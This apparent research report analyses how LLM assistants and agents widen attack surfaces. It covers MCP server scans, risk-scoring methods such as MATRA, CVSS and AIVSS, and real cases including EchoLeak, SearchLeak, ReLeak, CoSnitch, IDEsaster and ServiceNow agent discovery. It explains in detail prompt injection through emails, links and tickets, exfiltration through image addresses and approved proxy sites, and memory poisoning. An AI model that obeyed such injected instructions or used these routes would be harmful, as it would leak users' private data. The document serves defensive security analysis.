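### Exposed servers and flawed ones

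Studies of MCP servers have counted flaws as well as capabilities. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in June and July 2025. They reported 833 vulnerable servers, about 2.7% of the roughly 31,000 servers from which they could extract tools, all in four of the registries. Their scanner looked for code that passes a tool's input to a dangerous operation, such as running a command, without checking it. They checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37.

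Using another method, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 popular MCP servers written in Python (86%). For their paper, *MCP-in-SoS*, they ran code analysis tools on the servers. Nearly a third of their findings were missing authorisation checks, a broader kind of weakness than Li and Gao were looking for. A server that runs on its owner's computer and that only the owner can reach may not need such a check. Neither study's percentage is a general rate for MCP servers. A maker that compares two releases should use the same scanner and settings for both.

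For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026, including certificate records and package registries, and confirmed 640 live servers that anyone can reach over the internet. A server normally provides its list of tools on request, so part of the inventory could be collected without an attack. The inventory included 687 tools that appeared from their names, descriptions and parameters to run shell commands without a login.

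Padilla then sent harmless test attacks to 414 of the servers and found 68 flaws to report. Of these servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access, though some used fixed tokens or keys instead. Only one scan counted the servers that required no credentials at all, which were 106 of 464 (23%).

Padilla's results cover only servers reached over the web and exclude local servers, which may be the majority. Another scan had put the number of internet-facing servers above 21,000. The 226 confirmed servers that were not tested may also differ from those that were. The study is still relevant to a maker that publishes its product's functions through its own MCP server. That server is a new channel, and if it requires no login, every function behind it takes the least effort to use.

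Inventories also go out of date. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skills with outside dependencies had at least one dependency with no fixed version, so a skill's behaviour can change even if its author doesn't edit it. Li and Gao identified 516 listings that pointed to abandoned or renamed accounts, whose old names a stranger could register. A maker that approves an extension should record the exact version it examined and repeat the inventory when the version changes.

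### Abilities that nobody designed

Developers of ordinary software write each of its functions, whereas developers of LLM applications start with a model that can already do many things and try to confine it to a few. In *Beyond Jailbreak*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe the developer as a restrictor of capabilities and call the capabilities that remain the application's capability space. Their example is Rednote, a social media app that added a translation feature in early 2025. Users soon got the feature to perform other tasks.

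To see how well such limits hold, the researchers tested 199 popular applications from four platforms, including OpenAI's GPT store and ByteDance's Coze. They sorted the applications into 20 categories, such as education and weather, and gave each one tasks from the other categories. Of these applications, 144 (72%) could complete tasks from at least 15 categories. In a separate test with adversarial prompts, 178 applications (89%) completed at least one malicious task, and 17 did so when simply asked. A language model judged the answers, and people who reviewed 300 of its judgements found 94% of them correct.

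Of 11,176 applications whose instructions were public, 43% contained no constraints on what the model should do. When Zhang and colleagues added explicit constraints to test applications, the number of out-of-scope tasks fell by 5.3% to 80%, depending on the platform and model, and in one case from 15 of 21 to 3. Applications resisted these tasks better when the program itself set limits, as in traditional software, through a fixed sequence of steps or strict rules on the form of input and output.

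A model without tools can produce only text, which may still be harmful, but a model with tools can also take actions its task doesn't require. Suppose a developer gives an assistant a shell tool so that it can tidy a downloads folder. This adds one function to the code, but a model that can write programs could use that function to do anything the user's access rights allow. Instructing the model to tidy only that folder does not reduce what it could do, since an injected instruction may override the original one. An inventory should therefore describe a tool by the inputs it accepts and the rights it runs with, not by the job its developer intended.

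Platforms can add tools that the developer never chose. On AgentBuilder, a platform run by the Chinese company Baidu, 258 applications had a map plugin, and the researchers judged that 117 of them, including a divorce counselling application, did not need it. The platform had included the plugin by default, and the developers had probably forgotten to remove it. Developers who build an assistant on another company's platform should therefore list the tools actually connected to it, because their design documents may omit some.

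### A bill of materials for agents

Software makers already publish software bills of materials, which list a program's components so that customers can check them for known flaws. These lists do not show what the program has permission to do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an additional record for agents that lists each tool with its permissions and side effects, the agent's data sources and memory, the scope of its credentials, how far it can act without a person, and its approval steps and logs. For the software components, the record refers to the software bill of materials.

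Version 1 of the email client might add a software library for contacting the model's provider, and an ordinary bill of materials would list that library. Versions 2 and 3 might need no further libraries, so the bill of materials could stay the same while the assistant became able to search and send mail. The proposed record would list both functions as tools once the model could call them.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for 13 open-source agents. Seven combined a high degree of autonomy with tools in the upper risk tiers. They then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and a comparison program identified them all. This was an easy test, because every change was to a field that the program compares. The result confirms that a release process could flag such changes automatically if someone records them.

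They also calculated risk scores from the records, a task for which other researchers use attack trees. Two scoring formulas ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same risk label in only 46% of cases. The records are more useful as lists of changes than as a source of labels such as "moderate" or "high".

Its main weakness is that it depends on accurate declarations, and most of the declarations that Pandey and colleagues checked were wrong. They suggest a system in which a marketplace or independent assessor generates a profile from the submitted files and ties it to the exact version examined, but they have not built one. A maker can profile its own assistant more easily because it has the source code and can trace which functions the model's output reaches. For extensions that customers add later, the program could generate the profile on the customer's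 computer when the extension is installed and again whenever its tool list changes.

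## Scoring a whole deployment with attack trees

An inventory lists what an assistant can do, but not how much harm an attacker could cause with it or how likely that harm is. Security analysts often estimate both by expert judgement, following a written procedure so that others can check each step. In May 2026, Van hamme and colleagues published MATRA, a procedure of this kind for agents. It scores a deployment, which is one organisation's installation with its own data and settings.

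MATRA uses attack trees, which start with a harmful outcome and break it down into the steps that could cause it. To steal a painting, for example, a thief has to both get into the gallery and get the painting out. There may be several ways to do each step, such as through a door or a window, and the thief needs only one of them.

### From a harmful outcome to a route through the system

The analyst first uses the system's design documents, source code and settings to draw a diagram of how data moves through it. The diagram shows the assets that need protection, such as databases and passwords, and the points where data from outsiders enters. The analyst also lists possible threat sources and keeps only those with a motive and a realistic way in. Accidents also count as a threat source.

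Next, the people responsible for the system rate the business impact of each asset being leaked, altered or made unavailable. A low impact means limited losses and a quick recovery, while a high impact means major disruption and a recovery that may be slow or never happen. The analyst uses these ratings to define specific harmful outcomes, such as a leak of customer records from the live database, and draws an attack tree for each.

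Below the outcome, the tree lists the objectives an attacker must achieve. Each objective branches into techniques, such as prompt injection, which the analyst takes from public catalogues of known attacks. The lowest level lists vectors, which are concrete instances of a technique in this system, such as prompt injection through a support email.

The analyst then rates the likelihood of each vector by combining two factors in a lookup table. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite the controls already in place.

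| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Within an objective, the analyst takes the highest likelihood, because an attacker will choose the easiest vector. Across objectives, the analyst takes the lowest, because the attacker has to achieve all of them. With likelihood and impact each scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high), the risk is

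risk = impact × min over objectives (max over the vectors of that objective)

where the expression after the multiplication sign is the likelihood. The result can be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9.

This likelihood depends on defences, unlike the effort in Manadhata and Wing's ratio, so a filter that catches injected instructions can lower a MATRA score.

### A customer's email and other customers' records

Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on an imagined deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run shell commands, browse the web, send messages and edit files. A developer who runs an online booking service alone gives the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent also answers customers' support emails and queries the live database. The researchers identified nine harmful outcomes and rated the impact of eight as high.

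In one of these, a dishonest customer obtains other customers' records. The customer has little technical skill but, like anyone, can write to the support address. The attack has two objectives: getting the model to follow instructions hidden in an email, and getting the records out. The agent could email the records or send them to an outside server with a shell command. It could also put them in its Telegram reply, either in the address of an image, which the app loads automatically, or in a link, which the developer would have to click. Both objectives have a high likelihood, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9.

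OpenClaw can run shell commands in a container, an isolated environment that the developer can cut off from the network. This setting is off by default. Turning it on closes the shell route, but the messaging tool runs outside the container, so the agent can still email the records or put them in an image address. The risk stays at 9, but falls to 3 if the developer also restricts outgoing email to an approved list of recipients and removes web addresses that carry data from the agent's replies. The likelihood of manipulating the model stays high because the agent must read customers' email.

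Another outcome can occur without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid". Customers who have paid lose their bookings, and the payment system tries to refund them. Van hamme and colleagues rated the likelihood of such a mistake as moderate, which gives a risk of 6. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the risk to 3, but the agent can then no longer cancel bookings. They also suggest having a person confirm each change before it takes effect, which would preserve the agent's ability to cancel bookings.

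| Outcome | Threat source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | Customer | Default settings | High | 9 |
| Customer records leak | Customer | Containers without network access | High | 9 |
| Customer records leak | Customer | Containers, recipient list and cleaned replies | Low | 3 |
| Heavy queries disrupt the booking service | Competitor | Default settings | High | 9 |
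| Heavy queries disrupt the booking service | Competitor | Limits on database queries | Low | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted | Accident | Default settings | Moderate | 6 |
| Booking records corrupted | Accident | Read-only database access | Low | 3 |

MATRA rates the impact of database corruption as high because it uses the worst rating from any threat source, which here comes from deliberate attacks. Accidental corruption is rated only moderate, and with that rating the risk would fall from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3.

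The leak's final score of 3 applies only to a customer with little skill. In the lookup table, a vector's likelihood can drop from high to low only if the capability fit is moderate. The analysis also lists a more skilled competitor as a threat to the database. That competitor would have a high fit for the same vectors, so the same controls would leave a moderate likelihood and a risk of 6.

The agent's browser also runs outside the container, and neither the recipient list nor the cleaned replies limit which web addresses it can open. A developer would need to check that route before relying on the score of 3.

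### The easiest path and the full surface

Van hamme and colleagues recommend reading each tree in two ways. The weakest-link reading, which produced the risk scores above, considers only the easiest path. The full attack surface reading considers every feasible vector, because several comparable routes can be dangerous even if none stands out.

Switching on the container doesn't help on the weakest-link reading, since the risk is 9 either way, but it does on the full-surface reading, since it removes one route.

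The weakest-link score can mislead a developer who tests controls one at a time. The container, the recipient list and the cleaned replies each close a different route, and the risk stays at 9 unless all three routes are closed. A developer who tried each control alone and dropped those that made no difference would drop all three, although together they cut the risk to 3. The full-surface reading avoids this mistake, but it has no formula for adding up the vectors, so it cannot show how much each control contributes.

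The weakest-link reading is better for deciding whether a release is acceptable because an attacker needs only one open route, as with the email client.

The rule of highest and lowest likelihoods is also only a rough substitute for probability. If an attacker has three independent routes out and each works 40% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 78%, but the rule gives 40%. If two independent objectives each succeed half the time, the chance of achieving both is 25%, but the rule gives 50%. The score can therefore be too low or too high. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact.

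### Scores borrowed from known vulnerabilities

MATRA's likelihoods come from the analyst's judgement. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) tries to base likelihoods on published data instead. It uses attack–defence trees, which attach each defence to the step it makes harder, and takes its numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10.

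One part of a CVSS score, exploitability, measures how easy a flaw is to use. It is the product of four values and a constant:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV reflects how close the attacker must be, AC how complex the attack is, PR what access rights it requires, and UI whether a legitimate user has to do something. A simple attack over a network gets the maximum score of 3.89 if it needs no access rights or help from a user. For each step in a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the values of a known vulnerability that resembles it. Where no close match exists, as with some attacks on LLMs, they adapt the values of a similar one.

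They applied this to an assistant for patients and doctors that can read health records. Their trees cover three goals: interfering with treatment, leaking records and blocking access to them. Each path has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, followed by the attack itself. As in MATRA, the analyst rates a set of alternatives by the easiest one and a set of required steps by the hardest. The analyst scores impact only at the goal, so that the consequences of a step shared by several paths are not counted more than once.

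For prompt injection, the attacker first has to control what reaches the model, for example by taking over a user's account or computer. The table shows how different groups of controls change the attack path. The final column gives scores calculated with the CVSS formula from the published exploitability figures and an impact of 3.60.

| Controls | Precondition exploitability | Attack exploitability | Path exploitability | CVSS score |
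|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| On the attack only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| On all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| On both | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi also rate the cost of each control from 1 to 4. Requiring a person to approve important actions is rated 4, and it doesn't change the score once the preconditions are hard enough. They still recommend it as a last resort for treatment decisions. Logging and alerts don't change the score either, because they help after an attack has worked.

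Before any controls are applied, many attack paths score about 7.5, even when they involve quite different weaknesses. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that this happens because most paths start from a network and need no special access, and each goal has a single high impact. They advise using the scores to compare defences, not to decide which path is worst.

Even that comparison can go wrong in a product such as the email client, where a stranger needs no foothold because anyone can send a message. An analyst would have to add the stranger's route as a sixth precondition, with an exploitability of 3.89. Hardening the other five should not help against the stranger, but it makes at least three of them complex, and this method treats an attack as complex if at least half of its preconditions are. The path's exploitability would therefore fall from 3.89 to 2.22. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative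 to treat a tie as high complexity, but higher complexity lowers the score.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has a system for scoring individual flaws in agents, called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The latest version appears to be 0.8, released on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

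The analyst scores ten features of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). They are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and the ability to modify itself. If *B* is the CVSS base score and *F* is the sum of the ten features, then

uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

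AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

*T* reflects whether anyone has exploited the flaw. It is 1 if the flaw is under attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* reflects the strength of the defences. It is 1 if they are weak, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw's CVSS score is 2.1 and the features add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 and the final score is 7.1. This raises the flaw from low to high severity on OWASP's scale. OWASP recommends responding to an uplift this large by restricting the agent, since patching the flaw alone would barely help.

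The ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 but AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0, which put seven of them in the critical band, the highest. With so many flaws in the top band, the bands are little help to a software maker deciding what to fix first.

The formula also lowers the score only slightly when a capability is removed from an agent with a serious flaw. If the base score is 7.0, the features add up to 8, and a demonstration exists, the AIVSS score is 9.3. Removing the agent's tools and autonomy entirely lowers it to 8.7, unless the analyst also lowers the base score because an attacker can now do less. Rating the defences as strong, with no capability removed, lowers the score from 9.3 to 6.2. OWASP requires evidence for such a rating, but the multiplier it applies, 0.67, is provisional. The project chose it by consensus and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their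 defences work.

OWASP warns that the scores only put flaws in order. An increase from 5 to 6 does not represent the same added harm as an increase from 9 to 10, so analysts should not average scores or rank flaws within a band by decimals.

OWASP recommends repeating the assessment whenever the maker adds a tool, model, memory store or outside connection. A committee then uses the scores and its own judgement to classify the agent as high, moderate or low risk, which determines how much testing and approval it needs before release.

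### Whether two teams would reach the same score

All of these methods depend on experts, and no published study seems to have compared trees that two teams built for the same LLM product. The closest check is in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), which lists 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets agents make payments for users. Eight independent experts scored some of these threats with version 0.5 of AIVSS, an older version of OWASP's system. Of their 120 ratings, 111 (92.5%) fell in the same severity band as the reference score.

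This shows that people can apply the scoring rules consistently to a threat someone else has described. The experts did not have to find the threats or decide how they fit together, and two teams would probably differ most on those steps. Broad bands also make agreement easier. Only eight of the 48 threats reached the high band in any of the five protocol setups Aviv and colleagues examined.

The same threats can receive different severity levels under different scoring methods. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored threats to LLM systems with both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's general risk rating, which is separate from AIVSS. Where the levels differed, OWASP's was usually higher, and six threats were critical under OWASP's method but none were under CVSS. OWASP's method includes the attacker's motive, which CVSS leaves out, while CVSS includes whether a user has to take part.

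Van hamme and colleagues say that an attack tree can be only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues it draws on. An inventory taken from the code reduces this problem, because the analyst can check that every function the model can call appears in the tree. The inventory would reveal a route such as the browser but not a new attack technique, though the analyst can add one to the affected objectives without redrawing the rest of the tree.

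MATRA argues that its three-level scales limit subjective judgement because anyone can inspect the rating at each point in the tree. But with only three levels, a defence that makes attacks succeed half as often may leave the rating unchanged. When the impact is high, the only possible risk scores are 3, 6 and 9, so no control can bring the score below 3 unless it also reduces the impact. The method has also had only one published trial, on an imagined deployment with a single agent, and its designers did the scoring.

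A software maker also has to score deployments without knowing what data its customers will connect. It could score a few typical deployments before release, such as a small business with a shared mailbox and a hospital with patient records, and publish its assumptions with the scores. Customers could then keep the maker's attack trees and change the impact ratings to suit their own data.

Van hamme and colleagues suggest using results from test attacks to set the likelihoods more accurately, but those results also depend on judgement. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines Garak, a widely used tool that attacks a model automatically and reports how often it succeeds. An evaluator component decides whether each attack worked. In 22 of 25 attack categories, results varied so much between evaluators that the success rate was unreliable. A maker comparing two releases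 should use the same evaluator for both, as with the scanners for MCP servers.

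## Flaws found in released products after an assistant was added

Attack trees and scoring systems rely on analysts to imagine how an attack could run. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on products already in use. Their reports provide a rough test of attack surface measurement, which is whether an analyst who applied the method to each product before release would have noticed the exposure. The test is biased towards the method, because anyone who applies it now already knows where the flaw was.

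### EchoLeak: a stranger's email and a company's files

Microsoft 365 held companies' email, files and chats long before it had an assistant. A stranger could send an employee a message, but its text had no effect on the employee's files. Microsoft then added Copilot, which answers an employee's questions by searching the mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and putting the results in a model's input. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw that researchers found in January 2025, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

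Those researchers worked at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that an attacker only had to send an email, and the employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the search could return the attacker's email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email could then lead the model to include private data in an image address in its answer. The browser automatically loaded the image, which sent the data to the attacker. Anything in the model's input could leak, including the earlier conversation.

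Microsoft had built a defence against each stage of the attack. A classifier scanned incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. The classifier did not recognise the email as an attack, and the filter missed some forms of link. One of the approved sites, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch content from other addresses on request.

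Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft confirmed to Aim Security that the flaw had affected none of them. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a second score of 7.5. An analyst could have reached the 7.5 before release with Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack–defence trees, although many other paths in those trees have the same score.

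The method sum used for the email client might have missed EchoLeak. The attack took data already in the model's input, so the email did not have to influence any search. If Copilot searched only with the employee's own words, its five searches would keep the higher effort value and the sum would hardly rise. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email by itself, so Iyer and Babu's count of risky tools would have missed the attack too.

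Counting routes works better. The count is the number of untrusted sources times the number of private sources times the number of ways out. Copilot read at least one untrusted source, the mailbox, and had access to five private ones. An analyst who trusted the link filter and the browser rule would have counted no ways out, giving 1 × 5 × 0 = 0 routes. Counting the image display as a way out gives 1 × 5 × 1 = 5.

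Before release, Microsoft could have checked whether each approved site would contact an address that someone else supplies. The list of sites that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries. Aim's researchers went through the list in this way and tried SharePoint before they found the Teams service. The work was tedious, but it needed only knowledge that Microsoft already had.

Accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's summary page, *EchoLeak*, blames Copilot's default configuration and says that organisations can stop Copilot from using external emails. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added such options, so the setting may have been added after the discovery. When Aim found the flaw, Copilot by default read email from strangers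 while having access to all the data the employee could read, contrary to the rule that David C recommends.

### Copilot's later leaks

Willison did not consider EchoLeak a new pattern, and later flaws in Copilot support that view. Each of them combined text from an outside source, access to private data and a way to send that data out.

| Flaw | Made public | What the attacker sent | What the employee did | Way out | Fixed |
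|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | An email | Asked Copilot a question | An image, through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | A link | Clicked the link | An image, through Bing | By mid-June 2026 |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | December 2026 | An email | Asked Copilot a question | An image address, a link to a saved file, or code | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

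*SearchLeak* (2026), a report from the data security company Varonis, describes a flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, calendar and files. Many search pages accept a query as part of a link. On an ordinary search page, a stranger's link can usually do little more than start an unwanted search. Copilot, however, received the text in the link as an instruction, so a link to a genuine Microsoft site could make it search the user's mailbox and put what it found in an image address.

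The attack also needed two kinds of web flaw that, as Varonis points out, security engineers have known for years. Copilot's page cleaned each answer only after the model had finished writing it, but the browser displayed the text as it arrived. Bing, which was on the list of approved sites, fetched outside images on request. An attacker could not have used either flaw here without the model.

In SearchLeak, the model raises the score by increasing damage potential, whereas the email client's tools scored higher because effort fell. Anyone can write a search link, with or without a model behind the page, so its effort is 1 in both cases. On the email client's scale, a link that can only change what the user sees scores 1/1, and one that gives access to stored data scores 3/1. An analyst would have to rescore existing inputs whenever a model starts to read them.

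Varonis had already seen the same weakness in Microsoft's consumer assistant. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes that earlier flaw, which also required one click on a Microsoft link. The researchers were surprised that the technique also worked in the business product. A maker with one inventory of inputs for all its assistants could have checked the second product when it learned of the flaw in the first.

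Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), the two disagreed about whether the attack requires user action. That alone can explain the gap, because requiring user action lowers exploitability from 3.89 to 2.84, which reduces the score from 7.5 to 6.5 when impact stays at 3.60. Manadhata and Wing's effort value would be the same whether or not the user had to act.

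The team that found EchoLeak, now at the network security company Cato Networks, also found ReLeak. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) presents three attacks that start with an email and need no click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the three routes the data took out and when Microsoft closed each one. Cato knows of no real-world attacks using them. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that in one demonstration the data again left through Bing. Ravia's 2025 list of approved sites already included Bing, so that entry had been public for a year before SearchLeak and longer before ReLeak.

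Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox that blocked outgoing traffic, but AIAIAI.FYI notes that the block did not hold. An analyst who relied on the documentation would have counted outgoing traffic as blocked. A maker needs to test the release itself before setting a count to zero.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as concluding that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The record is consistent with Microsoft closing individual attack routes as researchers report them, but it does not show how many Microsoft found and closed itself.

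Some assistants also store what they learn, which adds an untrusted data item. One example is CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot described on a page hosted by the United Nations University. A web page that a user asked Copilot to summarise could write the attacker's instructions into Copilot's memory of that user. These instructions survived password changes and a switch to another device, and could influence later answers. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch in August 2026. A measurement that lists files and messages but leaves out the assistant's memory would miss this route.

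### IDEsaster: editor features that an agent can trigger

Integrated development environments (IDEs) are code editors that can also run programs, load extensions and apply settings stored with each project. These features developed over many years when programmers were normally the ones using them. AI coding tools add an agent that reads the project, edits files and runs commands.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had spent six months finding more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Cline and Windsurf. Marzouk calls the flaws IDEsaster. The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate editor features, and could steal data or run the attacker's code on the programmer's computer. Marzouk was most surprised that several of the attacks worked on every tool tested.

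An invented example shows how a harmless feature becomes part of an attack. Suppose an editor reads a settings file in each project and starts the code checker that the file names. In a project the programmer wrote, nobody else can change that file. The editor's maker then adds an agent that can read web pages and edit project files. Text on a web page may now lead the agent to name a different program in the settings file, which the editor will then start. On the email client's scale, the score for starting a program rises 3.75 points, from 5/4 to 5/1, although nobody changed that feature. The real increase is larger, because the scale stops at 5.

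An agent's ability to edit project files can be dangerous because other parts of the editor act on a file as soon as it changes. A list of the agent's tools would not reveal this. It would contain "edit a file in the project", which looks modest because the programmer can review the change and undo it. Manadhata and Wing's definitions do cover the case, because the file is a data item and the feature that reads it is an entry point. To apply them, an analyst would need a list of every feature that acts on a project file without asking the user. That list is long in a mature editor, and it grows when users install extensions. The makers of AI coding tools often did not write the editor, which makes the list harder to compile. Cursor's developers built it on Microsoft's VS Code, and Cline is an extension for existing editors.

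VS Code has a safeguard against a related danger, a stranger's project that already contains hostile files. Its Restricted Mode disables some features until the user confirms that they trust the folder. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring company, found that Cursor turned this mode off by default because it disrupted the AI functions. Cursor's makers had therefore added new ways to reach old features and also removed a check that protected some of them. A comparison of the functions in the two releases would miss the second change unless it also covered their default settings.

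Twenty-four of the flaws have CVE numbers, which shows that someone authorized to assign them accepted the flaws as vulnerabilities. At least seven others have no number. Products that share a weakness can each receive their own number, so the 24 may not be unrelated mistakes.

### Now Assist: agents that find one another

ServiceNow sells a platform on which companies keep support tickets and other records. Its access rules can let an employee create tickets without being able to read anyone else's. Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of LLM features, adds agents that work on those records. A function called agent discovery lets some of these agents pass tasks to one another even if no developer has connected them.

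In November 2025 AppOmni, a company that monitors business software for unsafe settings, published a test of agent discovery by its researcher Aaron Costello. Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello then created a user who could only write tickets and, as that user, wrote one with instructions for any agent that read it. When the administrator asked for the ticket to be categorised, the summarising agent brought in the more powerful agent, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into the user's own, where the user could read it despite having no right to see the original.

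ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and, where the platform could send email, to send records outside the company. The agents had the administrator's rights because Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of whoever starts the conversation.

Three defaults made this possible. The standard model supports agent discovery, agents published to the same chat channel automatically join the same team, and publishing an agent makes it visible to the rest of the team. AppOmni says that customers often do not realise their agents have been grouped. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings. Its position is partly reasonable, since customers can change all of these settings and the feature is meant to let agents cooperate,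 but customers who never open the settings are exposed without having chosen to be.

The exfiltration path in this case is unusual because the data never left ServiceNow. An attacker who can both write and read a ticket can use it to send input in and get data out. An analyst who looked only for internet connections would count no exfiltration paths.

Agent discovery would change the score of the summarising agent but not the total for the release. Without discovery, the summarising agent reads strangers' tickets and private tickets but cannot change anything, so it has no routes. With discovery, it gains the other agent's ability to write, so it has at least one. The total would stay the same because the record agent reads the same tickets, can open private ones and can write the result where the attacker will see it, which meets all three conditions without the other agent. A single figure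 for the product would have shown the danger but not the effect of the defaults, which let an apparently harmless request start the attack.

AppOmni recommends that agents ask for approval before they change records or send email, and that customers put agents with different tasks in separate teams. Separate teams would have stopped the demonstration, but the same ticket could still mislead the record agent if the administrator gave that agent the ticket directly. AppOmni accepts that separation only limits the damage. Requiring approval works in both cases if the administrator reads each proposed change.

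### Google keys that began to open Gemini

The Google case involves API keys, not prompt injection. An API key is a string of characters that tells Google which customer's project to bill, and a website that shows a Google map sends one with each request. For over a decade, Google told developers that these keys were not secrets, and its Maps instructions had them paste the key into the page's code, where any visitor can read it.

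Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes how existing Google API keys could gain new access after Google launched the Gemini API, which lets programs use its Gemini models. If anyone in a company enabled the API in a project, the project's existing keys could start to work for it, and Google sent no warning. New keys are also unrestricted by default, so they work for every service enabled in their project. Someone who copied a key from a map page on the company's website could then read files the company had uploaded to Gemini, run up charges or use up its quota, even though the website's code had not changed.

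Leon's team at Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked keys, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 2,863 working keys that gave access to Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

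The researchers reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers showed it examples from its own websites. By 12 December it had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini, and it promised to fix the underlying cause, but that fix was still unfinished on 2 February 2026. Google's published plans include limiting new keys made in AI Studio, its tool for Gemini developers, to Gemini alone. Leon would also like Google to check older keys and tell their owners, but concedes this would be an enormous job.

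Comparing two versions of the customer's website would not have caught the problem, because they would show no difference. If the analyst measured the whole Google project, including its enabled services, the Gemini API would appear as a new channel with new functions behind it. The score for those functions depends on who holds a key. Reading the uploaded files would score 3/4 if the analyst treated the key as a password, and 3/1 if the analyst knew that it was on a public page.

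Google was in the best position to notice the flaw. Manadhata and Wing's method requires an analyst to record the access rights that each new function needs, and here any unrestricted key from the project was enough. The analyst would then have had to establish who already had such keys, which was clear from advice Google had given developers years earlier. An analyst who measured only the Gemini API's source code would have found a check on every request and rated the functions as protected.

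The flaw also differs from the others because Google can remove it completely. A key limited to Maps cannot be used to access Gemini, no matter how an attacker words a request. Customers can also limit their existing keys without waiting for Google.

### What the reports leave out

None of these reports shows how often such flaws occur. Leon reports a count of 2,863 but does not say how many Google keys the archive contained or how many projects had Gemini enabled. The count also covers only pages that Common Crawl had collected. A company could judge its own risk much better from the share of keys affected than from the count.

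IDEsaster comes closest to giving a rate, because Marzouk reports that every tool tested had the problem. The Hacker News names eight products. If eight tools chosen at random all had the flaw, we could say with 95% confidence that at least 69% of such tools had it. But Marzouk presumably chose well-known tools, and may have refined the attacks on some before trying the others.

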